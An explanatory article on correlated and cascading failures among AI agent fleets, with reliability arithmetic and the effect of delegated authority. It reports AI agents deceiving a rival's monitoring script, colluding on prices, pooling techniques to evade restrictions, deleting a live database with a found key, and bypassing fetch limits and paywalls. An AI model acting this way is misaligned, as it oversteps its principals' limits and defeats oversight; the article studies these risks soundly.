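# Correlated failures among AI agents and the effect of delegated authority

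## What it means for AI agents to fail together

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions through tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Most current agents consist of a large language model inside ordinary software that runs a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent's delegated authority is what it may do without asking first, which covers its permissions, its budget, the reach and speed of its actions, and any right to instruct other agents. Agents' failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each agent failed independently.

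Suppose a wholesaler runs 1,000 agents. Three hundred buy stock, 500 answer customers and 200 maintain the company's software. A purchasing agent may place orders of up to $5,000 on its own, and a support agent may refund up to $200. A software agent may change the live website once the automatic tests pass, and may start helper agents for parts of a job. The company is the principal of all the agents, and they all run on the same model. The departments bought their agents separately, so the fleet wasn't designed as a team. The agents interact mostly by reading and editing the same supplier files, customer records and code.

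*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups. It found that companies have several agents but rarely connect them deliberately. The main exception is coding tools that start their own worker agents. Agents working for different people in a firm may still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

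Suppose each of two purchasing agents makes a serious error on one day in 100. If their errors are independent, both err on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If they always err on the same days, this happens once in 100 days. Their failures are correlated if they err together more often than once in 10,000 days.

The chapter *Dependent Failure Analysis* in the British Applied R&M (reliability and maintainability) Manual for Defence Systems defines failures as dependent when the probability that they occur together differs from the product of their individual probabilities. Strictly, this includes failures that coincide less often than chance would predict, which are not a concern. The manual distinguishes common cause failures, in which several items fail at or near the same time because of one shared cause, from cascade failures, which spread from one item to another. The International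 Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, notes that the potential for common cause failures makes redundancy less effective. If the wholesaler has a second agent check every large order, and that agent runs on the same model as the buyer, the check gives less protection than an independent one would.

### Common cause and cascade

Agents can fail from a common cause without any contact with each other. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started building a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the model underneath, so when all three match, their actions tend to match too. The shared name was harmless, but the same mechanism can lead agents to take the same harmful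 action. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

In a cascade, one agent's failure becomes part of what another agent works from, causing a second failure that would not otherwise have happened. Reid and colleagues describe the usual form, in which an agent accepts an earlier agent's erroneous output as valid input and the error passes along unnoticed, often with broader consequences at each step.

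When many agents make the same mistake independently, the result can look exactly the same from outside as when one agent's mistake spreads to the others. Suppose that 240 of a wholesaler's 300 purchasing agents order ten times as much packing tape as the warehouse needs, all on the same morning. This could happen because a supplier changed its price list from single rolls to cartons of ten, and the model that the agents share misreads the new layout, so each agent makes the same mistake on its own. It could also happen because one agent misread the list and recorded in the shared supplier file that tape still comes in single rolls, and the other 239 took the pack size from that file.

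In both versions, the finance department sees 240 oversized orders within an hour, all for one product and all from agents on one model. The versions differ in what would have happened without the first agent. With a common cause, the other 239 bad orders would still have been placed, whereas with a cascade, none or almost none would have been. The company can't rerun Monday, so it has to infer the cause from its records. For example, it can check whether agents that never opened the supplier file also went wrong, or whether the bad orders began just after a particular edit. The repair depends on the cause, because correcting the supplier file would end a cascade but wouldn't stop the model from misreading a price list.

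Those records may not settle it. As Reid and colleagues point out, the information is scattered across the contexts of many agents. The log may be incomplete, or too long for anyone to pick out the decisive step. Some harms have no decisive step, because they result from many individually reasonable actions.

Real failures can also mix the two. Agents on the same model share blind spots, which makes them worse at catching each other's errors, so a common weakness can let a cascade spread. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction for false consensus, where agents agree on a wrong answer. A shared model can lead them to the same error separately, or each can shift towards what seems to be the majority view. A unanimous vote looks the same in both cases. The field uses these terms loosely. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), for example, uses "correlated failures" to describe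 what happens when downstream agents accept one agent's hallucination as a premise, which is a cascade.

### How a cascade travels

A fault can pass between agents through their shared information environment, that is, the pages, files, records, memories and prices that several agents read and may also change. Or it can pass in messages that one agent addresses to another. Intent varies as well. An accidental cascade starts from an error. In a deliberate one, a person or an agent plants something in order to change what other agents do, though agents further down the chain may pass it on with no such aim. The wholesaler's fleet could suffer any combination:

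| | Accidental | Deliberate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Shared information environment** | A purchasing agent records the wrong pack size in the supplier file, and others order by it. | A seller's agent posts a false stock shortage on a public listing so that the wholesaler's agents will buy early. |
| **Direct messages** | A support agent asks a purchasing agent for "a replacement" without the part number, and the purchasing agent guesses. | An outsider's agent poses as a colleague and sends a support agent an instruction to pass on to the rest. |

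Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an accident caused by direct messages between agents. A contractor asks the company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a plain-text request that leaves out the departure airport and the fare class. The booking agent assumes, as it usually does, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The request contained nothing false, but the missing details were enough to cause the wrong purchase.

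Agents in a shared environment failed together in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work side by side. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event there when OpenAI's o3 began to refer to a 93-person mailing list that had never existed. According to the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, o3 told Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then searched for the contacts for four days, while humans repeatedly told them that there were none. AI Digest's log from the time attributes this persistence to the agents' memories, into which each had copied the belief. The belief spread mainly through the file and the memories, but o3's instruction to Sonnet was a message, so Reid and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that the belief passed between agents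 without any message. Because the agents ran on models from different companies, a shared model can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic tested how an agent handles deliberately deceptive messages. A listener agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could observe only through overlapping reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could in principle have identified the liar from contradictions between the reports. At higher rates of lying, routing accuracy fell to 0.62 for Claude Sonnet models, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85. Because the experiment had only one listener, it measures how readily an agent accepts a lie but not how far the lie would then spread.

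In another of Anthropic's experiments, the deception went through a shared server. Three copies of one model were each told to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew at first about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, planned to make its version of the program report the wrong language in an automatic status check, so that a rival's monitoring script would mistake the program for the rival's own and leave it alone. No person had asked for this deceit, which arose from the agent's pursuit of its task. People can also plant deceptive content, for instance by hiding instructions in a website or database that agents will read, a technique known as prompt injection.

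William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, has a slightly different focus. It deals with misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers or users intend, that is triggered by something in an agent's situation. In "agent-agent spread", misaligned ideas or behaviours pass from one agent to the next. In "environment-agent spread", a feature of a place where many agents work, such as an AI company's main code repository or a very common website, causes all of them to misbehave.

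Agent-agent spread is a cascade. Environment-agent spread can be a cascade or a common-cause failure, depending on who put the feature in the environment. If it was in the repository before any agent arrived, or an outsider added it, the agents fail from a common cause. If one of the agents wrote it while failing, the failure is a cascade through a shared environment. The wholesaler's price list and supplier file differ in this way. Anderson thinks AI companies and outside evaluators underestimate such correlated failures, though he considers them less dangerous than agents that secretly coordinate towards a lasting goal of their own.

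### Collusion and miscoordination

Correlated failure is easy to confuse with collusion. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including price-fixing that the sellers' own principals might welcome. For a principal, the troubling kind is cooperation between agents against the principal's wishes. The 240 tape orders involve no cooperation, because no agent gains from the others' orders or adjusts its own to fit them. Hammond and colleagues also note that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, so finding that agents acted alike does not show that they colluded.

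A pricing game that Anthropic ran shows how hard it can be to distinguish collusion from agents independently making the same choice. Between three and eight agents with identical costs each tried to maximise profit. Given a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After every direct channel was removed, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls both results collusion. The first plainly is, and the second probably is, because the agents could see and react to one another's prices. But matching prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, since identical agents with identical costs might well set identical prices anyway.

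Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but can't fit their actions together. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When paired, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model followed its training, and the failure came from the differences between them, whereas common-cause failures come from what agents share. Making agents more varied is an obvious remedy for shared faults, but it could therefore make coordination harder. Miscoordination can also overlap with cascades. Reid and colleagues classify the Sydney booking as miscoordination, which is reasonable because the agents had the same aim and misunderstood each other. It is also a cascade, because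 one agent's omission led to the other's mistake.

Collusion can begin as a failure that spreads from one agent to another. Suppose several software agents are stuck on the same task, and one finds a forbidden shortcut and leaves a note about it in a shared file. The next agent reads the note and copies the shortcut. This is a cascade, and it doesn't require either agent to cooperate with anyone. It becomes collusion when the agents start to leave notes for each other, ask for answers and divide up the work, because they are then acting together against limits that their principal set.

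Something like the later stage has happened on the public internet. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, which had permission only to read the web, found a way to write to an obscure German wiki. They used it to pool results and share techniques for getting round their restrictions. Anderson sees this kind of spread in the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where one agent cited "peers doing it" in its written reasoning to justify continuing. But he cautions that the agents probably would not have found the message board they used unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the agents shared an inclination to cheat before the spread began, and it is unclear how much the spread added.

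### Where researchers place the problem

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "correlated automation failure" in 2019, before today's agents existed, but joint failure still has no settled place in the classifications. Hammond and colleagues name three ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They sort these by the agents' objectives and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Correlated failure is not on that list, because agents can fail together whatever their objectives, through incompetence or a shared vulnerability. They place it instead under "network effects", one of seven risk factors, which covers the consequences of how agents connect. Cascades appear there as "error propagation" and common causes as "homogeneity and correlated failures". They attribute homogeneity to the cost of building the best models, which few organisations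 can afford, so a great many agents end up depending on a handful of models.

Other lists classify these failures differently. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) counted cascading failures and "monoculture collapse" as separate failure modes. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. A year later, they treated monoculture as a condition that makes cascades and false consensus more likely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a security list from the organisation OWASP, which describes cascading failures as one fault that spreads and compounds into system-wide harm. That description does not cover a fault that affects every agent separately, like the misread price list.

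Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, that errors can pass between agents and that agents with the same base model or tools may show correlated failures. They judge that empirical evidence from deployed systems "remains limited", but expect the risk to grow as multi-agent systems spread. The report came out in February 2026, before the summer's incidents, and the evidence may have been limited partly because firms had not yet connected many agents.

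*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (August 2026) states that joint failure among agents on a shared base model is "no longer a conjecture", but the firmest number it cites supports this only indirectly. In a system of three agents that classified cases of network intrusion and hospital readmission, joint errors occurred 3.53 times as often as they would have if the agents' errors were independent, and 57.2% of errors occurred while the agents agreed. The agents were older kinds of statistical classifier, each of a different type, and the experiment did not vary whether they shared a model. It therefore shows that agreement can hide error even among dissimilar systems, but not how much a shared language model adds.

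## The arithmetic of failing together

Correlation among the wholesaler's 1,000 agents doesn't change the average number of failures per day, but it does change how many agents fail on a bad day. If each agent has probability p of making a serious error on a given day, the expected number of failures among N agents is Np, because averages add even when failures are correlated. With N = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the company should expect an average of 10 failures a day.

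The spread around 10 depends on the pairs. Each agent's score has variance p(1 − p). If the scores of any two agents have correlation r, their covariance is rp(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice), which gives:

Variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

When r = 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is 9.9. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 3, so on most days between 4 and 16 agents fail. When r = 0.1, the bracket equals 100.9 and the standard deviation is about 32.

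A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice in any one pair of agents. If one agent fails, the chance that a particular other agent fails on the same day is about 11% instead of 1%. The two fail together about once in 917 days, compared with once in 10,000 days if they were independent. But the fleet contains 499,500 pairs, and the covariance of every pair adds to the variance of the number of agents that fail each day.

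The same formula gives the effective number of independent agents. Among n independent agents, the share that fails on a given day has variance p(1 − p)/n. Among N correlated agents, it has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. The two are equal when

n = N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

For the wholesaler at r = 0.1, n is 9.91, so 1,000 agents give about as much protection against an unusually bad day as 10 independent ones. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, n can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, so doubling the fleet to 2,000 would raise n only to 9.96.

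| Correlation r | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Effective number of independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.4 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1 |

The bottom row describes a common shock. On any day there is a 1% chance of an event that makes all 1,000 agents fail, and they never fail for any other reason. On average, the company has no failures on 99 days in 100 and loses the whole fleet on the other, so the average is still 10 failures a day. If the agents failed independently, the chance of losing all of them on the same day would be 0.01^1000, or 1 in 10^2000.

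### Equal correlation, different worst days

Knowing p and r is not enough to determine how likely total failure is. The three fleets below all have 1,000 agents, p = 0.01 and r = 0.1 (to within rounding), so they have the same average, standard deviation and effective number.

| Fleet | What happens | Chance that more than half fail on a given day | Chance that all fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
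| Limited shock | On one day in 11, 110 agents chosen at random fail. On other days none do. | 0 | 0 |
| Varying conditions | Each day has its own failure rate, usually near zero and occasionally high. Given that rate, agents fail independently. | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 10^23 |
| Rare total shock | About once in 1,000 days, every agent fails. On other days each fails independently with probability 0.009. | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

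(The daily failure rate in the middle row follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, uses the same distribution for voters' shared accuracy.)

This is because r describes pairs. It fixes how often two agents fail together, but when they do, a third might fail too nearly always or hardly ever, and so might a fourth. The chance that all 1,000 fail depends on how the whole group behaves.

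Banks have the same difficulty with loans that default together. Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, worked out every possible distribution of the number of defaults for a given p and r, assuming interchangeable borrowers. Each distribution is a mixture of extreme cases, in each of which at most three different totals can occur. The limited shock is one of these extreme cases, since its total is always 0 or 110. They also stress that data on joint defaults are scarce, which makes it hard to tell which distribution applies. According to *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), p and r matter most outside the extreme percentile, while the tail depends on the tail of the factor the borrowers share. The wholesaler could reasonably use p and r to decide how many staff it needs for an ordinary bad week, but they are a poor guide to whether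 it could lose the whole fleet.

Even a year of records might not reveal the correlation. The fleet with the rare total shock has about a 69% chance of getting through a year without one. Its logs would then show around nine failures a day, and an analyst who estimated r from them would get roughly zero.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and a majority vote decides the output. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently, and its supporters hoped that using separate teams would ensure this.

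Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write to one specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it, which later authors call the difficulty of x. Two programs picked separately from this population both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this becomes

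Chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

where p is the average of θ, and so the chance that a single program fails. The variance can't be negative, so on average the two programs fail together at least as often as independent ones would. They match the independent rate only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Somebody picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26, not 0.25, even though neither coin affects the other. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), gives an example with a larger effect. There are five possible inputs, and one easy input makes up 99% of use. A single program fails with probability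 0.0058. Two programs both fail with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.0000336 that independence would give, because almost all failures come from rare inputs that most programs get wrong.

When agents fail from a common cause, r is the variance of difficulty divided by p(1 − p). Two purchasing agents that never communicate will have correlated failures if some price lists are harder to read than others. A low average failure rate doesn't prevent this, because a fleet that is nearly always right can still have all its failures on the same few lists.

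Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

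Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, and the excess is 100 standard deviations. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain these faults. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

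Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. Students wrote the programs, which is an obvious objection to the result, but Knight and Leveson had noted in the original paper that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They also cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications and did not mean that voting was useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that majority votes among three of the student programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some trios were still worse than some single programs.

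Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave AI coding agents the same task (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million-input trial, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. When the researchers formed every possible trio of programs and took majority votes, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. They regard this as strong evidence for the method.

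The averages overstate how much voting helped. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it single programs averaged only about 173 failures. About two-thirds of the trios never failed. The rest failed on an average of 416 inputs, and at most 419, because two or more of their programs had made the same mistake. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Voting removed an error completely when only one of the three programs had it, but hardly at all when two did.

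If the trouble is that everybody finds the same inputs hard, one response is to make the teams work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt-Lee model to programs written by two deliberately different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty function. The chance that a program from each method fails on the same input is then

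p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

and, unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that half of all inputs are tables and half are free text. Programs by method A fail on 2% of tables and never on text, and programs by method B do the reverse. Each method fails 1% of the time overall. Two A programs fail together with probability 0.0002, twice the independent figure, whereas an A program and a B program never do.

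Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They still expect two programs written by different methods to do better than two written by the same method, if the methods are equally reliable. If the second method is much less reliable, the pair may fail more often, even when the methods differ greatly. Superficial differences, such as programming language, may not help much either. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

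### When extra voters stop helping

Companies can run several agents on one question and take the majority answer. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

When voters' errors have shared causes, *Odds Law* proves that the panel's error rate instead approaches, as the panel grows, the proportion of cases on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Extra voters therefore stop helping once the panel gets nearly all the other cases right. Eckhardt and Lee had earlier derived the same limit for software, but added half of the proportion of cases on which voters are exactly 50-50.

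Suppose the wholesaler wants a panel of agents to check large orders and can choose between two. Agents on the steady panel are right 90% of the time on half the orders and 60% of the time on the other half. Agents on the panel with a blind spot are right 80% of the time on nine orders in ten and 30% of the time on the rest. Every agent is right 75% of the time overall, and r = 0.12 on both panels.

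| Number of voters | Steady panel | Panel with a blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% right | 75% right |
| 3 | 81% | 83% |
| 101 | 99% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

On the steady panel, correlation only slows the gain in accuracy from adding agents. The other panel can't exceed 90% accuracy however many agents it has, because most of them are wrong about the same tenth of the orders. A trial with three agents per panel would favour the second panel, even though the steady panel is more accurate with enough agents.

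Papers on voting among AI systems often rely on the variance formula, which gives the same result for both panels. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) correctly warns that when r is positive, the variance of the vote share never shrinks to zero, so more agents don't guarantee better decisions. But a vote share can vary a good deal without crossing one half. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates a panel's accuracy by treating it as a smaller number of independent voters and applying a bell curve. For very large versions of the two panels above, its formula gives an error of 4.8% for each, while the true figures are 0 and 10%.

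Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each agent's vote depends on a hidden score, part of which all the agents share. If the scores are normally distributed, even an infinitely large panel errs with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ). Here a is one agent's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores, not r. If each agent is right 80% of the time and ρ = 0.5, adding agents can reduce the panel's error from 20% to 11.7% at best. With the correlations that Li and Hai measured between models from different families, an infinitely large panel would still have between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate.

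Adding voters can also reduce accuracy. In the blind spot, one agent is right 30% of the time and a majority of three only 22%. A larger panel therefore does better on easy cases and worse on hard ones, and the gains can level off while the losses are still growing. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions were better than any larger number. In another, every input that caused failures did so in 60% of programs, so a single program was more reliable than any panel.

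Results with language models fit this picture. In *Unanimously Bullish*, the majority of three trading calls was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation was 0.96, so the three votes were worth only 1.03 independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent votes at r = 0.3. It reports that giving the voters different reasoning strategies, an obvious way to vary their errors, did not solve the problem.

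In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. The best single model scored 90.5%. Comparing the vote with that model is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked, and the weaker models had equal votes. But models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average, and voting can't correct errors that most of the models share.

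A company might respond by requiring unanimity. Suppose each agent wrongly approves 25% of bad orders. Five independent agents would all approve a bad order only 0.1% of the time, but if they always agree about bad orders, the figure is still 25%. Unanimity can then be weaker evidence than a split vote. Suppose each agent also approves 80% of good orders, and the agents judge those independently. All five approve 33% of good orders and 25% of bad ones, so a 5-0 vote barely favours the order. A 4-1 vote could only come from a good order, because the agents never split on bad ones. Li and Hai show that milder forms of this can occur whenever agents' votes are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. This is one way agreement between similar agents can be what Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls "an artefact of shared vulnerability".

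### The beta-factor

Engineers who design reactors and other hazardous plants have to estimate the probability of failures from a shared cause before an accident happens. The nuclear industry led this work, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the industry's first guideline to 1975. The simplest method, the beta-factor model, splits each component's probability of failure, p, into a part βp that comes from a shared cause and a part (1 − β)p that belongs to that component alone. *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page from the software company PTC, explains that the method assumes every component in the group fails when the shared cause occurs.

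The chance that two backup components both fail is then about βp + [(1 − β)p]². With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is roughly 0.0011, about eleven times the chance for independent components. With a third component, the chance that all three fail would drop only to about 0.0010, because the shared term, βp, stays at 0.001 however many components there are.

For the wholesaler's 1,000 agents, these values produce the fleet with the rare total shock. When p is small, β and r are nearly equal, but using β requires an extra assumption, that a shared fault strikes every agent. This assumption is a sensible precaution for a fault in the model that all the agents use, but too pessimistic for a confusing price list, which could mislead the 300 purchasing agents but not the 200 that maintain software. The analyst therefore has to decide which agents belong in the group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission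 (NRC) describes such a group as components, usually similar ones, with a high potential to fail from the same cause.

We estimate β from experience by counting all failures in the group and judging which of them had a shared cause. Suppose 1,000 days of logs contain 10,000 agent failures, and 1,000 of these happened on a single day when the model misread something. Then β = 1,000/10,000 = 0.1. This estimate depends entirely on one event, and would have been zero if the logs had ended the day before. More detailed methods, such as the alpha-factor model, also use the number of agents that failed in each event. They can represent shocks that hit only part of a group, but they need data from even more events.

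Nuclear operators reduce the problem by pooling records from many plants, and the IEC's safety standard 61508 includes a procedure for deriving β. Companies with AI agents will find it harder to build such a record. A valve may keep the same design for decades, while a company may change the model behind its agents several times a year, and failures under the old model might reveal little about the new one.

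## Why more delegated authority makes joint failures worse

The total loss on a bad day depends on how many agents fail and how much damage each one's delegated authority lets it do. If losses add up, correlation doesn't change the average loss as long as the average number of failures stays the same. For example, if the wholesaler's 1,000 agents average 10 failures a day and each failure causes the same loss, a, the expected daily loss is 10a whether the failures are spread out or happen together. A company that could pay any loss and cared only about the average could therefore ignore correlation.

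Correlation starts to matter when losses exceed recovery capacity, the amount of damage that people and backup systems can absorb or reverse at one time. Suppose the wholesaler keeps a $5 million reserve against its agents' mistakes and refills it every night from revenue. If the agents lose more than $5 million in one day, the company can't pay its suppliers.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents and a reserve that covers $5 million in losses a day. If each agent has $1,000 of authority, the failure of the entire fleet costs $1 million, which the reserve can cover. If each has $100,000, the reserve covers only 50 failures a day. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of failing each day, the average daily loss is $1 million, and the chance that more than 50 fail on the same day is less than 1 in 10^19. If the agents instead all fail together on 1% of days and never fail otherwise, the average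 daily loss is still $1 million, but there is a 1% chance each day of losing $100 million.

If L is the day's loss and R the recovery capacity, the uncovered loss is max(0, L − R). With $100,000 per agent, it averages almost zero when failures are independent and $950,000 a day when they are joint (1% of $95 million). Days with small losses don't make up for this, because the reserve never holds more than $5 million.

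| Authority per agent | Failures the reserve covers in a day | Chance of exceeding the reserve if failures are independent | Chance if all agents fail together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | All 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $10,000 | 500 | Practically 0 | 1% |
| $100,000 | 50 | Less than 1 in 10^19 | 1% |
| $250,000 | 20 | About 1 in 670 | 1% |
| $500,000 | 10 | About 42% | 1% |

If each agent has authority over $5,000 or less, the reserve covers the loss even when every agent fails. At $500,000 per agent, independent failures alone can ruin the company, and they exceed the reserve far more often than joint failures do, although a joint failure would cost $500 million. In the wide range between these amounts, the company's safety depends on whether failures are correlated.

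When failures are partially correlated, a modest increase in authority can have a sudden effect. In the fleet with the limited shock, 110 agents fail on one day in 11. At $40,000 per agent, the shock costs $4.4 million, which the reserve always covers. At $50,000, it costs $5.5 million, which is more than the reserve can cover, so the company misses a payment on one day in 11.

### A clean record and a fleet-wide shock

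Companies tend to raise an agent's authority after it has worked well for a while. After a year without serious trouble, the wholesaler could point to 365,000 agent-days of experience (1,000 agents for 365 days). That is good evidence about the errors agents make separately. But a fleet-wide shock either happens on a given day or doesn't, so for these shocks the year provides only 365 observations.

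If the daily chance of a shock is q, the chance of n days without one is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that would still produce n shock-free days 5% of the time satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After a year without a shock, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the shock rate is below about 0.8% a day, which would still allow three shocks a year. Anyone who mistakenly treated every agent-day as a separate observation would get a limit 1,000 times lower. Bringing the limit down to one shock in 10,000 days would take 30,000 shock-free days, or 82 years.

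This is an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower. It also assumes that the rate stays constant, but a new model may partly restart the count. Other companies' records are of limited help, because a thousand firms using the same model would all encounter a fault in it on the same day.

Authority can easily grow faster than the evidence supporting it. Suppose the wholesaler allows each agent $1,000 at first and $100,000 after a clean year. After the first 30 clean days, the shock rate could still be about 10%, for an expected loss of roughly $100,000 a day. After the year, the rate could be 0.8%, for an expected loss of about $800,000 a day. The expected loss could be higher after the year because the company has raised each agent's limit 100 times over with only about 12 times as many clean days as evidence.

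### The parts of authority

The sums above cover only an agent's budget, which is one part of its authority, and even the budget is easy to misjudge. The wholesaler's purchasing agents may place orders of up to $5,000 without asking. This limits each order but not the day's spending, so an agent that places 20 orders a day can spend up to $100,000 a day.

The faster an agent acts, the more it can do before anyone stops it. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. If a purchasing agent places one bad $5,000 order a minute and a person needs ten minutes to notice and stop it, the agent spends $50,000. If 300 agents make the same error at the same time, they spend $15 million in those ten minutes.

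An agent with permission to affect enough systems can do as much damage as a large group of agents that fail together. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how an automated check stopped an agent inside the company. During a long session, the agent had tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of programs that run together on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.

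In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was doing a routine task at a startup called PocketOS when it found an access key in the code. Smith (2026) recounts in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent used the key to delete the company's live database and its backups. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, also reports that this took nine seconds. The task didn't require control over the database, but the agent had access to whatever the keys within its reach could open.

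The reserve example holds R fixed, but an agent that can change backups, payment controls or cancellation systems can reduce recovery capacity at the same time as it causes a loss. The wholesaler should therefore count a backup as recovery capacity only if the agents it protects against can't delete it.

Agents can also go beyond the access their principals meant to give them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites and servers:

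- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching pages.

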